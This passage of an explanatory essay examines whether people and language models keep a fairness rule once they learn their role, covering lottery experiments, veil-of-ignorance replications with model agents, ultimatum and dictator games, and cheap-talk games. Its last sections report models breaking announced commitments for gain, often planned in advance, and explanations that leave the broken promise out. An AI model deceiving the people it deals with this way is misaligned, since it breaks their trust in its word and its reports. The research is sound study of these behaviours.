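A player who votes for equal shares and then claims 20 tokens has broken an agreement to gain money. Other people reverse a choice after a draw without gaining anything, and many of them believe they followed the same principle both times. Whether they did depends on if the principle was about people's chances before the draw or what people end up with.

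### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Suppose two people have equally strong claims to an indivisible prize. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance, so it is fair ex ante, before anyone knows the result. Ex post, once the coin has landed, one person has the prize and the other has nothing. Any other way of awarding the prize would also leave them unequal.

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means treating equal claims equally. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that when two people have equal claims to one prize, a lottery does this only in part, because it gives both the same chance but only one the prize. Destroying the prize would be perfectly fair, since both would get nothing, but wasteful. Broome thinks we should hold a lottery when the benefit of awarding the prize outweighs the unfairness of the result. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, agrees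 that a chance partly satisfies a claim, but argues that fair outcomes always come first, so fair chances matter only when the available outcomes are equally fair.

Harsanyi's theory maximises the average, so it rules out preferring a lottery. If the prize is worth v whoever gets it, a coin toss between two people is worth ½v + ½v = v, the same as giving the prize to one of them directly. According to Piller, the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this conflicts with people's sense of fairness, because they think the toss is better.

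Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to explain why one toss is enough. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell a story by the economist Mark Machina about a mother with one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss, and Ben points out that his mother can now either give Abby the treat or toss again, and that by her own preferences she should toss again. But the loser of the second toss could make the same argument, and so on for ever. The mother replies that Ben has had his chance.

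The mother's reply assumes that a past chance of winning still counts after the toss is lost. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, defend this assumption, following Machina. Somebody who reasons like the mother is "resolute" and can stand by a fair lottery without being forced to. A person who considers only what is still undecided will want another toss, unless an outside arrangement binds her to the first. Trautmann and Wakker thought that people would most plausibly consider chances before a draw and results after it, but they knew of no study that had looked for this switch.

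### Twenty lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues looked for it in a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, where 702 people took part in versions of one task. Twenty lottery tickets gave two poor Kenyan families a chance of a $10 donation. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets between the families, and the participant divided the other ten. Participants saw photographs of 16 similar households, including the two families, but didn't know which two they were, so they had no reason to think that one family deserved more than the other. They were all paid a flat $15, so they had nothing to gain from their decision.

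Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A. A participant can even out the chances by giving all ten of hers to family B. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, though not which one. The computer's tickets can no longer win, so B is certain to win unless she changes her allocation. If she moves five tickets to A, each family again has an even chance.

Each of these choices looks fair, but together they favour A. If the computer gives A c of its ten tickets and the participant ends up giving A five of hers, A's chance of winning, measured from the start, is (c + 5) / 20. This is 75% when c = 10 and 65% when c = 8. She would keep the overall chances even only by leaving her first allocation unchanged.

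In the main versions, 239 participants each made four allocations without knowing they could later revise them. The winning ticket was one of theirs half of the time, which gave 478 pairs of first and final choices. In 44.3% of these pairs, the participant first evened out the overall chances and then switched to an equal split of her own tickets. In 17.2%, she evened out the overall chances and kept that allocation, as the mother in Machina's story would have done. Counting people instead of choices, 78.9% of the 71 participants who had not met the second kind of question before revised at least one allocation.

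Participants who had already divided tickets after a partial draw in earlier rounds still showed the same pattern. Most participants also cared how the tickets were divided. In another version, the researchers offered to increase the donation if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused an extra 10 cents in 75% of these tasks, and nearly half the time they refused an extra $5, which would have made the donation 50% larger.

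### Inconsistency or a single rule?

Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations for the switch. The first is that participants are consequentialists, who judge an allocation only by its consequences, in this case each family's chance of winning. They want those chances to be even but fail to follow through, so their preferences are inconsistent over time. A participant who recognises this failing should want to be bound to her first choice.

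On the second explanation, participants follow a simple rule of equalizing people's positions when luck has made them unequal. They apply it to whatever is still undecided, which is all twenty tickets before the draw and only their own ten afterwards. The researchers call the rule "naive" because it ignores how the two decisions combine. But a participant who follows it breaks no principle by switching, since the rule doesn't require keeping the overall chances at 50%. She should want to remain free to switch, because being bound to her earlier choice would stop her from doing what she thinks is right.

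The two explanations predict the same switch when the second choice comes as a surprise, so the researchers added two tests that could distinguish them. The table also includes the resolute participant, who does not switch.

| Type of participant | Surprise second choice | Plan made before the draw | Offer to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent consequentialist | Switches to an equal split of her tickets | Repeats her first allocation | Accepts, if she expects to switch |
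| Follows the simple rule | Switches to an equal split of her tickets | Plans an equal split of her tickets | Declines |
| Resolute about fair chances | Keeps her first allocation | Repeats her first allocation | Does not mind |

In the planning test, 46 participants first divided their tickets as usual. Then, before learning anything about the draw, they gave instructions for what to do if one of their tickets won. The two questions were equivalent, because a participant's tickets matter only if one of them wins. Even so, 66% of the first allocations evened out the overall chances, but only 16% of the plans did. In 57% of the plans, participants split their own tickets equally. The figures were almost the same when people revised their allocations after the partial draw (15% and 53%), so the switch doesn't depend on people changing their minds when they learn its result.

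The commitment test gave a less clear result. After four tasks with surprise revisions, 72 participants did four more in which they could decide in advance to give up the chance to revise. They asked to give it up 40.6% of the time, asked to keep it 30.2% of the time, and said they did not care 29.2% of the time. A second group of 79 people divided similarly. Taken alone, these figures slightly favour the first explanation.

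However, the people who asked to be bound were mostly those who did not tend to switch. In the first four tasks, 16 of the 72 participants (about 22%) made the typical switch both times they could. They later asked to be bound only 17% of the time and to stay free more than half the time. Another 14 participants, who had never revised anything, asked to be bound more than 65% of the time. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that many people who had no wish to revise simply wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. Participants who asked to stay free revised 85.4% of the allocations they could.

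Participants' explanations also support the second reading. Almost everyone who made the typical switch wrote that they had tried to equalise the families' chances both times, and some said their reasoning had not changed. Nobody mentioned a conflict between the two choices. People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, but these accounts are consistent with the plans.

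The researchers conclude that following a simple rule is the most common attitude, though they don't say how many participants held it. The closest thing to a count is in the appendix to the working-paper version of *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018). Of the 72 participants, 17 at least once evened out the chances, asked to stay free and then switched, and 32 at least once evened out the chances and asked to be bound. The same person could be in both groups. More than 17 were probably willing to switch, because people who stayed free could revise only when one of their own tickets had won.

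Some participants do fit the first explanation. In 41% of the tasks in which people bound themselves to even chances, the same person had made the typical switch at least once before. Some of them may have noticed how switching affected the overall chances and wanted to prevent it. Offering commitment also cut the share of choices that followed the typical pattern from 36.8% to 17.4%, so it changed what people chose as well as saving them some typing.

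Participants may also have misunderstood how the two decisions combine. Someone who realized that her revision had raised family A's chance to 75% might regret it, and the researchers leave open how many would. They tried a simpler task with 61 other people, in which a coin toss decided whether the computer's division of the $10 or the participant's would count. The typical switch still occurred in 26.2% of cases, so confusion about lottery tickets can't explain all the switching. The lower rate might mean that confusion explains some of it, although the researchers had expected fewer switches for theoretical reasons.

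Participants had no stake in the result, which is the more serious limitation for a choice behind a veil. Andreoni and colleagues ask whether people with something to gain would adopt whichever idea of fairness suited them.

Their findings also show that a sincere switch can do harm, as in their example of health insurance. While everyone is healthy, people may think it fair for insurers to offer everyone a policy priced according to their risk. Once some of them fall ill, the same people may think it fair to forbid insurers from charging the sick more. But if people expect that change, they have less reason to buy insurance while they are well, and the original arrangement starts to fail even if nobody is selfish.

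### When a switch is a breach

A participant who changes rules after the veil lifts may therefore be applying the same principle to a new situation. Her switch counts as a breach of the original principle only if all of these conditions hold:

- She meant her first choice to bind her after the reveal.
- She has learned nothing morally relevant since then.
- The switch follows her role's gain.

The last condition is stricter than the ordinary idea of a broken promise, since people can break promises without gaining anything. But a switch that brings no gain is poor evidence that self-interest has overridden fairness. The typical switchers in San Diego do not meet the last condition, because they could not gain. Those who asked to stay free do not meet the first condition either.

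In the earlier example, rule E pays the giver and the receiver 50 each, rule K pays them 90 and 30, and the bystander gets 40 under both. Suppose a participant agrees to E as a final arrangement, draws the role of giver and pays out under K. If she has learned nothing except her role, she meets all three conditions. K's larger total doesn't justify the switch, because she could have worked it out behind the veil. She also can't use the San Diego participants' defence, because luck assigned the roles, and under a rule of equalising what luck has made unequal she would choose E.

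The same defence is more plausible for someone who switches from K to E. Behind the veil, K is fair in one sense, because everyone has the same one-in-three chance of each role. After the draw, only the payoffs can still be equalised, and E makes them more equal. A giver who switches for this reason gives up 40, so her switch is not a self-serving breach, and neither is a bystander's. A receiver gains 20, so her motive is less clear.

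Whether asking for E is a breach depends on what she originally agreed to. If she accepted K for whichever role she might draw, she accepted the risk of getting 30 in return for a chance of getting 90. She has had that chance, as Ben has, so asking for E because she lost is a breach. It is not a breach if her first choice was only provisional. A researcher who wants to detect breaches, in people or in language models, therefore has to make clear at the start whether the choice is final.

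Suppose that the receiver agreed to K as final and then learns that she needs medicine costing 45, which she can afford under E but not under K. Her illness is morally relevant news if nobody could have taken it into account behind the veil. Being assigned the receiver's role was not, because she knew that it might happen and what it would pay. Piller explains that, in Broome's theory, needs can give people claims, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Her claim may now be stronger than the giver's, so the principle that once allowed K can support E. Her gain of 20 from the change doesn't make it a breach.

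Not every need has this effect. Piller's example is needing an onion to cook dinner, which obliges very few people to supply one. A need also matters less if the participants allowed for it when they chose the rule. If they knew that some receivers would need medicine and still agreed to K, they had already accepted that some would go without.

The receiver may also be using a real need as a pretext. One way to check is to ask what she would do if she were the giver and learned that the receiver needed the medicine. If she would still keep the 90, the need is not her reason for favouring E.

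## What do language models choose with and without knowledge of their role?

In some studies, language models behind a veil of ignorance choose a principle for distributing income. In others, models know their role and divide money or judge a share. The two kinds of study use different games and instructions, and mostly different models.

### The original group experiment

Frohlich and Oppenheimer designed their group experiment to see whether people behind a veil would side with Rawls, with Harsanyi or with neither. In the basic version, nobody had to work for the money. Students in groups of five considered four principles:

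- Make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls argued.
- Make the average income as high as possible, as Harsanyi argued.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Each student first went through the four practice rounds alone. The principle the student chose determined which of several income distributions applied. The student then drew a slip from a bag to learn their income class, and was paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, explain that the slip also showed what the same class would have earned under the other principles. In one of these rounds, a student who had chosen the highest average and drew the low class got 60 cents, and could see that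 the highest minimum would have paid $1.30. Students kept their slips, and the researchers thought, based on the later discussions, that students had learned a good deal from them.

The group then discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one, which would set everyone's pay at higher stakes. If they failed, the researchers picked a distribution at random. The students ranked the four principles at the start, after reading about them in detail, after the practice draws, and at the end.

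Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran 98 sessions in Canada, the United States and Poland, including some with paid work. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average income with no conditions, and only one chose Rawls's principle. In the discussions, students worried about people going hungry but also wanted to keep a reason to work hard and a chance of getting rich.

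### The same experiment with model agents

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* adapted this experiment for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The researchers told the agents to behave like college students. Each agent had a limited memory and a bank balance instead of real pay. The agents took turns discussing the principles, for up to ten rounds by default, and voted by secret ballot. Unlike the students, they took no comprehension test and could not propose their own principles.

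The main experiment used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers repeated it with three Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families) and three American ones (an open model from OpenAI and two versions of Grok). They also repeated it with the Gemini models after changing the language of the agents' instructions.

| Groups | Highest average with a minimum | Highest minimum | Another principle | No agreement |
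|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Agents, main experiment | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Agents, Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents, American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents, English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents, Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents, Spanish | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main experiment, 29 of 33 agent groups chose the principle that most people favoured, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. The researchers conclude that agents agree with one another more than people do, noting that 9% of agent groups failed to reach a decision, compared with 21% of human groups.

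The human figure is probably misleading. Across all of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions that required unanimity, only seven groups failed to agree, all in Poland. The experimenters there had mistakenly told groups to vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock, whereas groups in North America could keep talking. The replication's human baseline also includes seven groups that failed to agree, almost certainly the same ones. Among groups that agreed, 23 of 27 human groups and 29 of 30 agent groups chose the average with a minimum, a gap that chance could easily produce.

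The differences between the agent groups are harder to dismiss. Fourteen of the 33 groups that used Chinese models chose Rawls's principle, compared with four of the 33 that used the other American models and none in the main experiment. But there were only three models from each country, so one unusual model could account for much of the difference. The result is therefore weak evidence about Chinese and American models in general.

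Almost half of the Spanish-language groups failed to agree on a principle, but 17 of the 19 that did agree still chose the average with a minimum. The language seems to have affected whether agents agreed more than which principle they chose. In a test of whether a model keeps its rule, even the choice behind the veil may therefore depend on details unrelated to fairness.

### What the practice draws can show

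The practice rounds come close to a two-stage test, but agents draw a new class each round. An agent that chooses the highest average and draws the low class has already received its 60 cents. Choosing differently in the next round can't change that payment, so the agent has no selfish reason to abandon the principle.

An agent might still abandon the rule in reaction to experience. For example, a poor result could make the risk more vivid and lead the agent to prefer a guaranteed minimum. In the earlier example with rules E and K, however, a receiver who had agreed to K would still be the receiver when asked again, and would gain 20 points by switching to E. The practice rounds offer no such incentive.

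The changes in ranking that *NormCoRe* reports don't isolate the effect of the draws either, because they compare each agent's ranking before any contact with the group to its ranking after the discussion. Agents moved towards their group's choice much more strongly than people did, but they could have been persuaded by arguments or have copied the majority. The original design included a ranking straight after the draws, which would have separated their effect from the discussion's, but neither the replication's results nor its appendix reports one for the agents. The code and prompts are public, so somebody could rerun the experiment and record that ranking.

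### Choosing between societies

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a 2025 workshop paper, Dong, Ma and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed four open models individually, without group discussion. The models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, chose between four societies, each with one high and one low income, knowing that a random draw would assign them to one of the two positions.

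| Society | High income | Low income | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

All four models avoided society A, although it has the highest average. Phi-4 consistently chose complete equality, while Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 tended to choose B or C, which have some inequality. These choices could reflect a concern for the worst-off or a dislike of risk, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

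In a second survey, each society also had low, moderate or high social mobility, the chance of moving from the low income to the high one. DeepSeek-R1 now chose society A in 33 of 100 runs, always with moderate or high mobility. Phi-4 chose society D with high mobility every time.

Phi-4's choice is odd because everybody in society D earns $40,000, so mobility can't make any difference. The other models made similar choices. Together, the four models chose D with high mobility 145 times, D with moderate mobility 45 times and never chose D with low mobility. They seem to have chosen "high mobility" because it sounds attractive.

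A third survey gave the models a known starting position, such as the high income in society A, and asked whether they would stay or move. They rarely chose equality, with society D receiving 43 of 782 choices, compared with 190 of 400 in the second survey. This could mean that the models stopped valuing equality once they knew their position.

The detailed results don't fit that explanation. Models that started with $100,000 in society A had the most to lose by leaving, yet they left in 92 of 100 runs. In 61 of those runs they moved to society C, where even the better-off earn only $50,000. Models that started with $10,000 in society A moved to C in 78 of 100 runs. So knowing their position made only a modest difference to where the models went.

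A simpler explanation is that society C was now labeled as having high mobility, while D had no mobility level. Given the second survey's results, we would expect such a label to attract models whatever their position. Dong and colleagues also combined the results of all four models in the third survey, so we can't tell whether Phi-4, which had favored equality most consistently, was among the models that stopped favoring it.

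### Offering a share and accepting one

Economists often use the ultimatum game to study how people behave when they know their role. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. In experiments, people typically offer a little over 40% of the sum.

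In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran this game with six models and stakes from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model how much it would offer as proposer and, separately, what minimum share it would accept as responder.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
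| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

In these results, each of the six models offered more on average as proposer than the minimum it would have accepted as responder. A player with a self-serving idea of fairness might instead offer little as proposer and demand a lot as responder.

However, the lowest share a responder will accept isn't necessarily the share it considers fair. A purely selfish responder accepts a tiny amount because the alternative is nothing. GPT-5 mini's two figures look like selfishness in both roles, with no standard of fairness. We therefore can't tell from this game whether these models would change their view of a fair rule when they changed roles.

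Behavior also differed widely between situations, which the averages don't show. Araujo and Uhlig asked the models either to play for themselves or to advise a human user, against either a person or another AI. For a $10 stake against another AI, they estimate that the larger Llama model offered about 92% when playing for itself but advised a human to offer about 20%. Other models changed less. DeepSeek's offers were about 13 percentage points lower when it advised a human, and GPT-5 mini's about 10 points lower.

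Some models' offers also depended on the responder and the stakes. DeepSeek offered about 27 points more when the responder was a person, while Gemma offered about 24 points less. Raising the stakes tenfold lowered the smaller Llama model's offers by about 13 points and DeepSeek's by about 5, but it raised Gemma's by about 6 and made no clear difference to GPT-5 mini's. So if a change of role also changes whose money is at stake or who the other player is, a model's choice could change for reasons unrelated to temptation.

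Many models explained their generous offers as a way to reduce the risk of rejection, and most appeals to fairness were part of the same argument. Mistral once recommended keeping $1 and giving an AI responder the other $9 to make acceptance more likely, which is a poor strategy if the aim is to make money. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

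### Dividing money when nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say, so the divider need not fear rejection. The giver in the earlier example is in this position. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared the two games using ten models and stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They asked each model 150 times in each condition, which gave 3,000 answers per model across the two games.

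Their instructions came from an earlier experiment with people in north-east India and had been written partly to encourage low offers. The instructions told the proposer that the way to leave with the most money was to offer as little as possible. People in that experiment offered only 19% on average, well below the usual 40%.

Several models did not follow the hint. In ultimatum games with stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, GPT-5.1 offered an average of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%, GPT-4o 34% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 28%. GPT-4 (23%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (20%) were close to the human average. Kimi K1.5 offered 6%, DeepSeek-R1 4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%.

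A selfish player should give no more as dictator than as proposer, because a dictator needs nobody's consent. Five of the ten models followed this pattern, most strongly DeepSeek-R1, which almost always gave the other player nothing. The other five, including GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. Polachek and colleagues see this as a failure to understand the difference between the games. Another possible cause is that the ultimatum instructions contained a longer argument for a minimal offer, which may have lowered those offers.

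Complete control over the money did not make these five models take more of it. A model's apparent generosity can depend heavily on its instructions. In most cases, telling a model that it already had 493 rupees reduced its offers, and adding another reminder to respond like a human increased them.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of instructions more systematically in *Benevolent Dictators?*. They ran the dictator game with eight models, usually with $10 to divide, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Some system prompts were empty or a single line, and others were long ones from commercial chatbots. For each system prompt, they used ten neutral wordings of the request to avoid relying on a single phrase, and repeated each wording ten times.

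Most models typically gave away half, whereas people give about 28% on average. When models departed from an equal split, they usually gave more than half. The main exception was Qwen 2.5, which more often kept the larger share. The short system prompts changed little, but the long one from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Grok's prompt had a similar effect on those two models, while Claude's made no significant difference.

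Einwiller and colleagues present these shifts in plots and don't give effect sizes, so we can't compare them directly with the effects of stakes or opponents. They also describe Llama inconsistently, first as one of the models that became more generous and later as one that hardly changed. But even a small change in wording can change a decision. Gemini gave away far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", and the message that reveals the role in a two-stage test adds much more text than that.

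### Judging one's own share

The generosity in these games doesn't seem to carry over to every kind of decision. *Fair Like Us?* gave models a share of ten objects divided among four people, who valued the objects differently. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions as a group of 150 people. In some versions, the model saw what every share was worth to its owner and could swap its own for somebody else's.

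Every model made a swap in more than 80% of cases where one would help both sides, while people did so in less than half. Some people also made swaps that helped another person but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were significantly more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

Models often give away half of a sum of money but won't give up a slightly better bundle. An equal split is an obvious answer when a model has $10 to divide, but no such answer stands out when it has to choose between bundles, and comparing their values leads naturally to choosing the best one.

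The models' written reasoning supports this. When the researchers offered a swap, three models whose reasoning they analysed thought mainly about their own gain in 65% to 97% of cases, excluding divisions in which nobody envied anyone. When the researchers instead asked whether the share was acceptable and showed how the others valued the bundles, the same models mostly checked whether they would prefer somebody else's bundle to their own.

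How the question was asked also changed how often models seemed satisfied. People called their share acceptable 73% of the time but turned down a swap only 31% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, calling its share acceptable 25% of the time and turning down a swap 46% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, the two rates were close (30% and 26%).

If a model is first asked which rule is fair and later asked to divide the money, it might answer the first question by a standard of fairness and the second by its own payoff. It could then appear to abandon its rule even if being told its role had no effect.

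The models in *Fair Like Us?* also judged only their own shares. They were stricter than people, but we don't know whether they would have been equally strict about somebody else's share. Their standard would be self-serving if they accepted for others the same small shares they rejected for themselves, but they may just have a demanding standard that they apply to everyone.

### Putting the two halves together

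Phi-4 was tested in both kinds of study, and it appears to switch away from equality once the veil is lifted. In Dong and colleagues' survey, it consistently chose complete equality behind the veil. In *Fair Like Us?*, where its share was known, it made selfish swaps more often than people did.

But Phi-4 had not agreed to any rule before it made those swaps. The societies in the survey differed in money income, while the bundles contained objects that each person valued differently, so a preference for equal incomes doesn't determine which swaps are allowed. Phi-4 may also have chosen equality because it was the safest option. If so, self-interest could explain both its choice behind the veil and its swaps for a better bundle once it owned one.

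Comparing different studies of the same family of models is even less reliable. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model offered 33% in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, the full DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% in Polachek and colleagues' version, and a DeepSeek chat model nearly always split the money equally in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator game. All three models had known roles, so the veil can't explain the differences. The model versions, games and instructions all varied. If we compared one of these results with a choice that another DeepSeek model made behind the veil, we could find almost any amount of switching, depending on which result we picked.

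Together, the studies show that models have recognisable preferences behind a veil of ignorance and that many share money generously when they know their role, though both results can change with the model and the wording. The studies can't show whether a particular model would abandon its own rule, because that requires the same model to choose a rule and then face a reason to break it.

This generosity also makes commitment harder to measure. Suppose a model in the giver's role pays out the equal rule E in 95 of 100 runs when it has made no earlier choice. If it then chooses E behind the veil and pays it out in 97 of 100 runs, we learn very little about commitment, because the model would nearly always have divided the money equally anyway. In the exclusion game, hardly any active human players claimed the equal share without an agreement, so an agreement could have a much larger effect.

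A generous model may break its rule by choosing K behind the veil and then paying out E as giver. A simple count of broken rules would include this switch, although it is the opposite of self-serving.

Commitment is easier to detect in models that would otherwise keep most of the money. DeepSeek-R1 almost always kept everything as dictator when the instructions pointed out where the money was. If it had first chosen equal shares without knowing its role, and then split the money equally under the same instructions, the earlier choice would be a plausible explanation for the split. Polachek and colleagues did not give it that earlier choice, but other researchers have let models say what they will do and then checked whether they do it.

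## Do language models keep announced commitments when breaking them pays?

In several studies from 2026, language models played games in which each player announced an action and then privately chose what to do. Economists call such announcements cheap talk because they aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. An announcement is a narrower commitment than an allocation rule because it covers only the player's own next move. But we can compare it with what the model then does, whereas the ultimatum and dictator games include no earlier statement to compare.

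### When breaking an announcement pays

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, each with three to five players. One model played at a time. It received the rules, its own announcement and the other players' announcements in a single message, then chose an action. Each game lasted one round, and the rules set no penalty for breaking an announcement.

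To work out when breaking an announcement pays, the researchers assume that the other players will keep theirs:

gain from deviating = (best payoff the player could get) − (payoff from keeping the announcement)

A profitable deviation exists whenever this gain is above zero. The gain is the same idea as temptation in the earlier example, where a giver who agreed to rule E has a temptation of 40.

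In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. Suppose three players announce that they will contribute everything. If they do, the pool of 15 becomes 22.5 and each gets 7.5. If one contributes nothing, the pool of 10 becomes 15. That player gets 5 from the pool and keeps 5 tokens, for a total of 10, which is 2.5 more than if all three had contributed. The other two get 5 each, which is 2.5 less.

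Some profitable deviations hurt nobody. In the fishing game, three players each catch up to five fish, and if they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose a model announces that it will catch two fish and the others announce four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one instead, it gets one fish and the others get four each. This still counts as a broken announcement, though it would be odd to call it a betrayal.

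### How often models deviated

On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The lowest rate was 29.4%, for the smaller of two Qwen3 models, and the highest was 68.2%, for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues divide the deviations into four types and report how often models took the chances they had for each:

| Type of deviation | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Chances taken |
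|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Not worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | Not better | 19.3% |

Models were therefore much more likely to break an announcement when doing so did not hurt the group. A giver who abandons E most resembles the selfish type, because the receiver loses 20. However, the researchers measure group welfare differently in each game, and the label depends on that measure. If they used total payoffs, replacing E with K would count as win-win, because K has the larger total.

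Individual models differed widely from the 38.4% average. Selfish deviations occurred mostly in the public goods game and the Diner's Dilemma, in which each diner orders a cheap or an expensive dish and all split the bill equally. The detailed results imply that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and the larger Qwen3 model broke nearly every announcement in these two games when they could gain by doing so. The smaller Qwen3 model never broke one in the public goods game.

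The overall deviation rate of 56.6% should also be compared with the rate expected from a model that ignored its announcement. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same choices, and the number of scenarios implies that they used each possible announcement equally often. A model that ignored its announcement would match it by chance half the time in the three games with two actions and one time in six in the three games with six actions, so it would deviate in 66.7% of scenarios on average. GPT-5 mini deviated in exactly 66.7% of scenarios, and its rate in each game also matched the rate expected by chance. Its assigned announcement seems to have made no difference to what it did.

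Shi and colleagues argue that models that break announcements assigned to them would probably also break their own. That is possible, but a model may have less reason to keep an announcement that somebody else wrote for it. A model that has worked out for itself why an equal division is fair might give its choice more weight, or at least try to stay consistent with it.

The prompt also favoured breaking announcements, because it instructed the model to maximise its final payout and didn't tell it to keep its word. In the public goods example, a model that follows this instruction literally should contribute nothing. The model's deviation from its announcement shows that the announcement didn't outweigh the instruction, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do without an instruction to pursue money.

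Everyone in these games has the same options and payoffs, so the models did not learn a new role between announcing and acting. The model was also given its announcement and the incentive to break it at the same time. The results therefore can't show how a model responds when it commits first and later learns that keeping the commitment would lower its payoff.

### Explanations that leave out the promise

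The researchers had GPT-5.1 rate how far the models' explanations for 20,428 deviations acknowledged the broken announcement. In about 54% of cases, the explanation either did not mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. This share ranged from 21% for the larger Qwen3 model to 89% for GPT-5 nano, and exceeded half for only four of the nine models.

Shi and colleagues conclude that models mostly pursue the payoff without reflecting on the promise. GPT-5 mini's results fit this conclusion, since its choices and most of its explanations ignored the announcement. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the promise into account without writing that down. Some explanations may also be paired with the wrong actions. In one printed example, the smaller Qwen3 model's explanation supports keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its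 recorded catch is five.

Other models did discuss the promise and broke it anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then took five fish and pointed out that there was "no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". Its reasoning is close to Binmore's view of unenforced agreements.

### Announcements that models make themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every player privately planned an action and an announcement, announced an action in turn, and then privately chose an action. Afterwards the players saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

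The researchers count a broken announcement as planned if the private plan had already named a different action from the one the model announced. The table covers groups in which all five players used the same model. It shows the share of announcements that players broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaks that they had planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
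| Diner's Dilemma (diners split the bill) | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar (going pays only if fewer than half go) | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing (overfishing destroys the lake) | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma (someone must give up a reward) | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods (everyone shares the pool) | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
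| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across the whole table, players broke about 49% of their announcements and had planned about 79% of those breaks. So these models did not reliably keep commitments they had announced themselves. We can't tell whether making the announcement themselves helped, because the two studies used different models and numbers of rounds.

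The prompts may have encouraged planned deception. They told the models to maximise their payout, and asked separately what action the model intended to take and what it would say in public. Separating the questions suggests that the answers could differ. Before the final choice, the prompt also reminded the model of its private plan. A model that simply carried out this plan would count as a premeditated liar if it had announced something different.

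No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama broke only a tenth of its announcements in the fishing game but nearly all of them in the El Farol bar game. Claude kept every announcement in the weakest-link game, where all five players announced and chose the highest effort. But a player who lowered their effort would have earned 4 instead of 5, so Claude had nothing to gain by breaking its announcements.

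### Broken promises that help others

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements almost equally often, but in opposite directions. The payoffs with five diners are:

| Orders | Payoff from the cheap dish | Payoff from the expensive dish |
|---|---|---|
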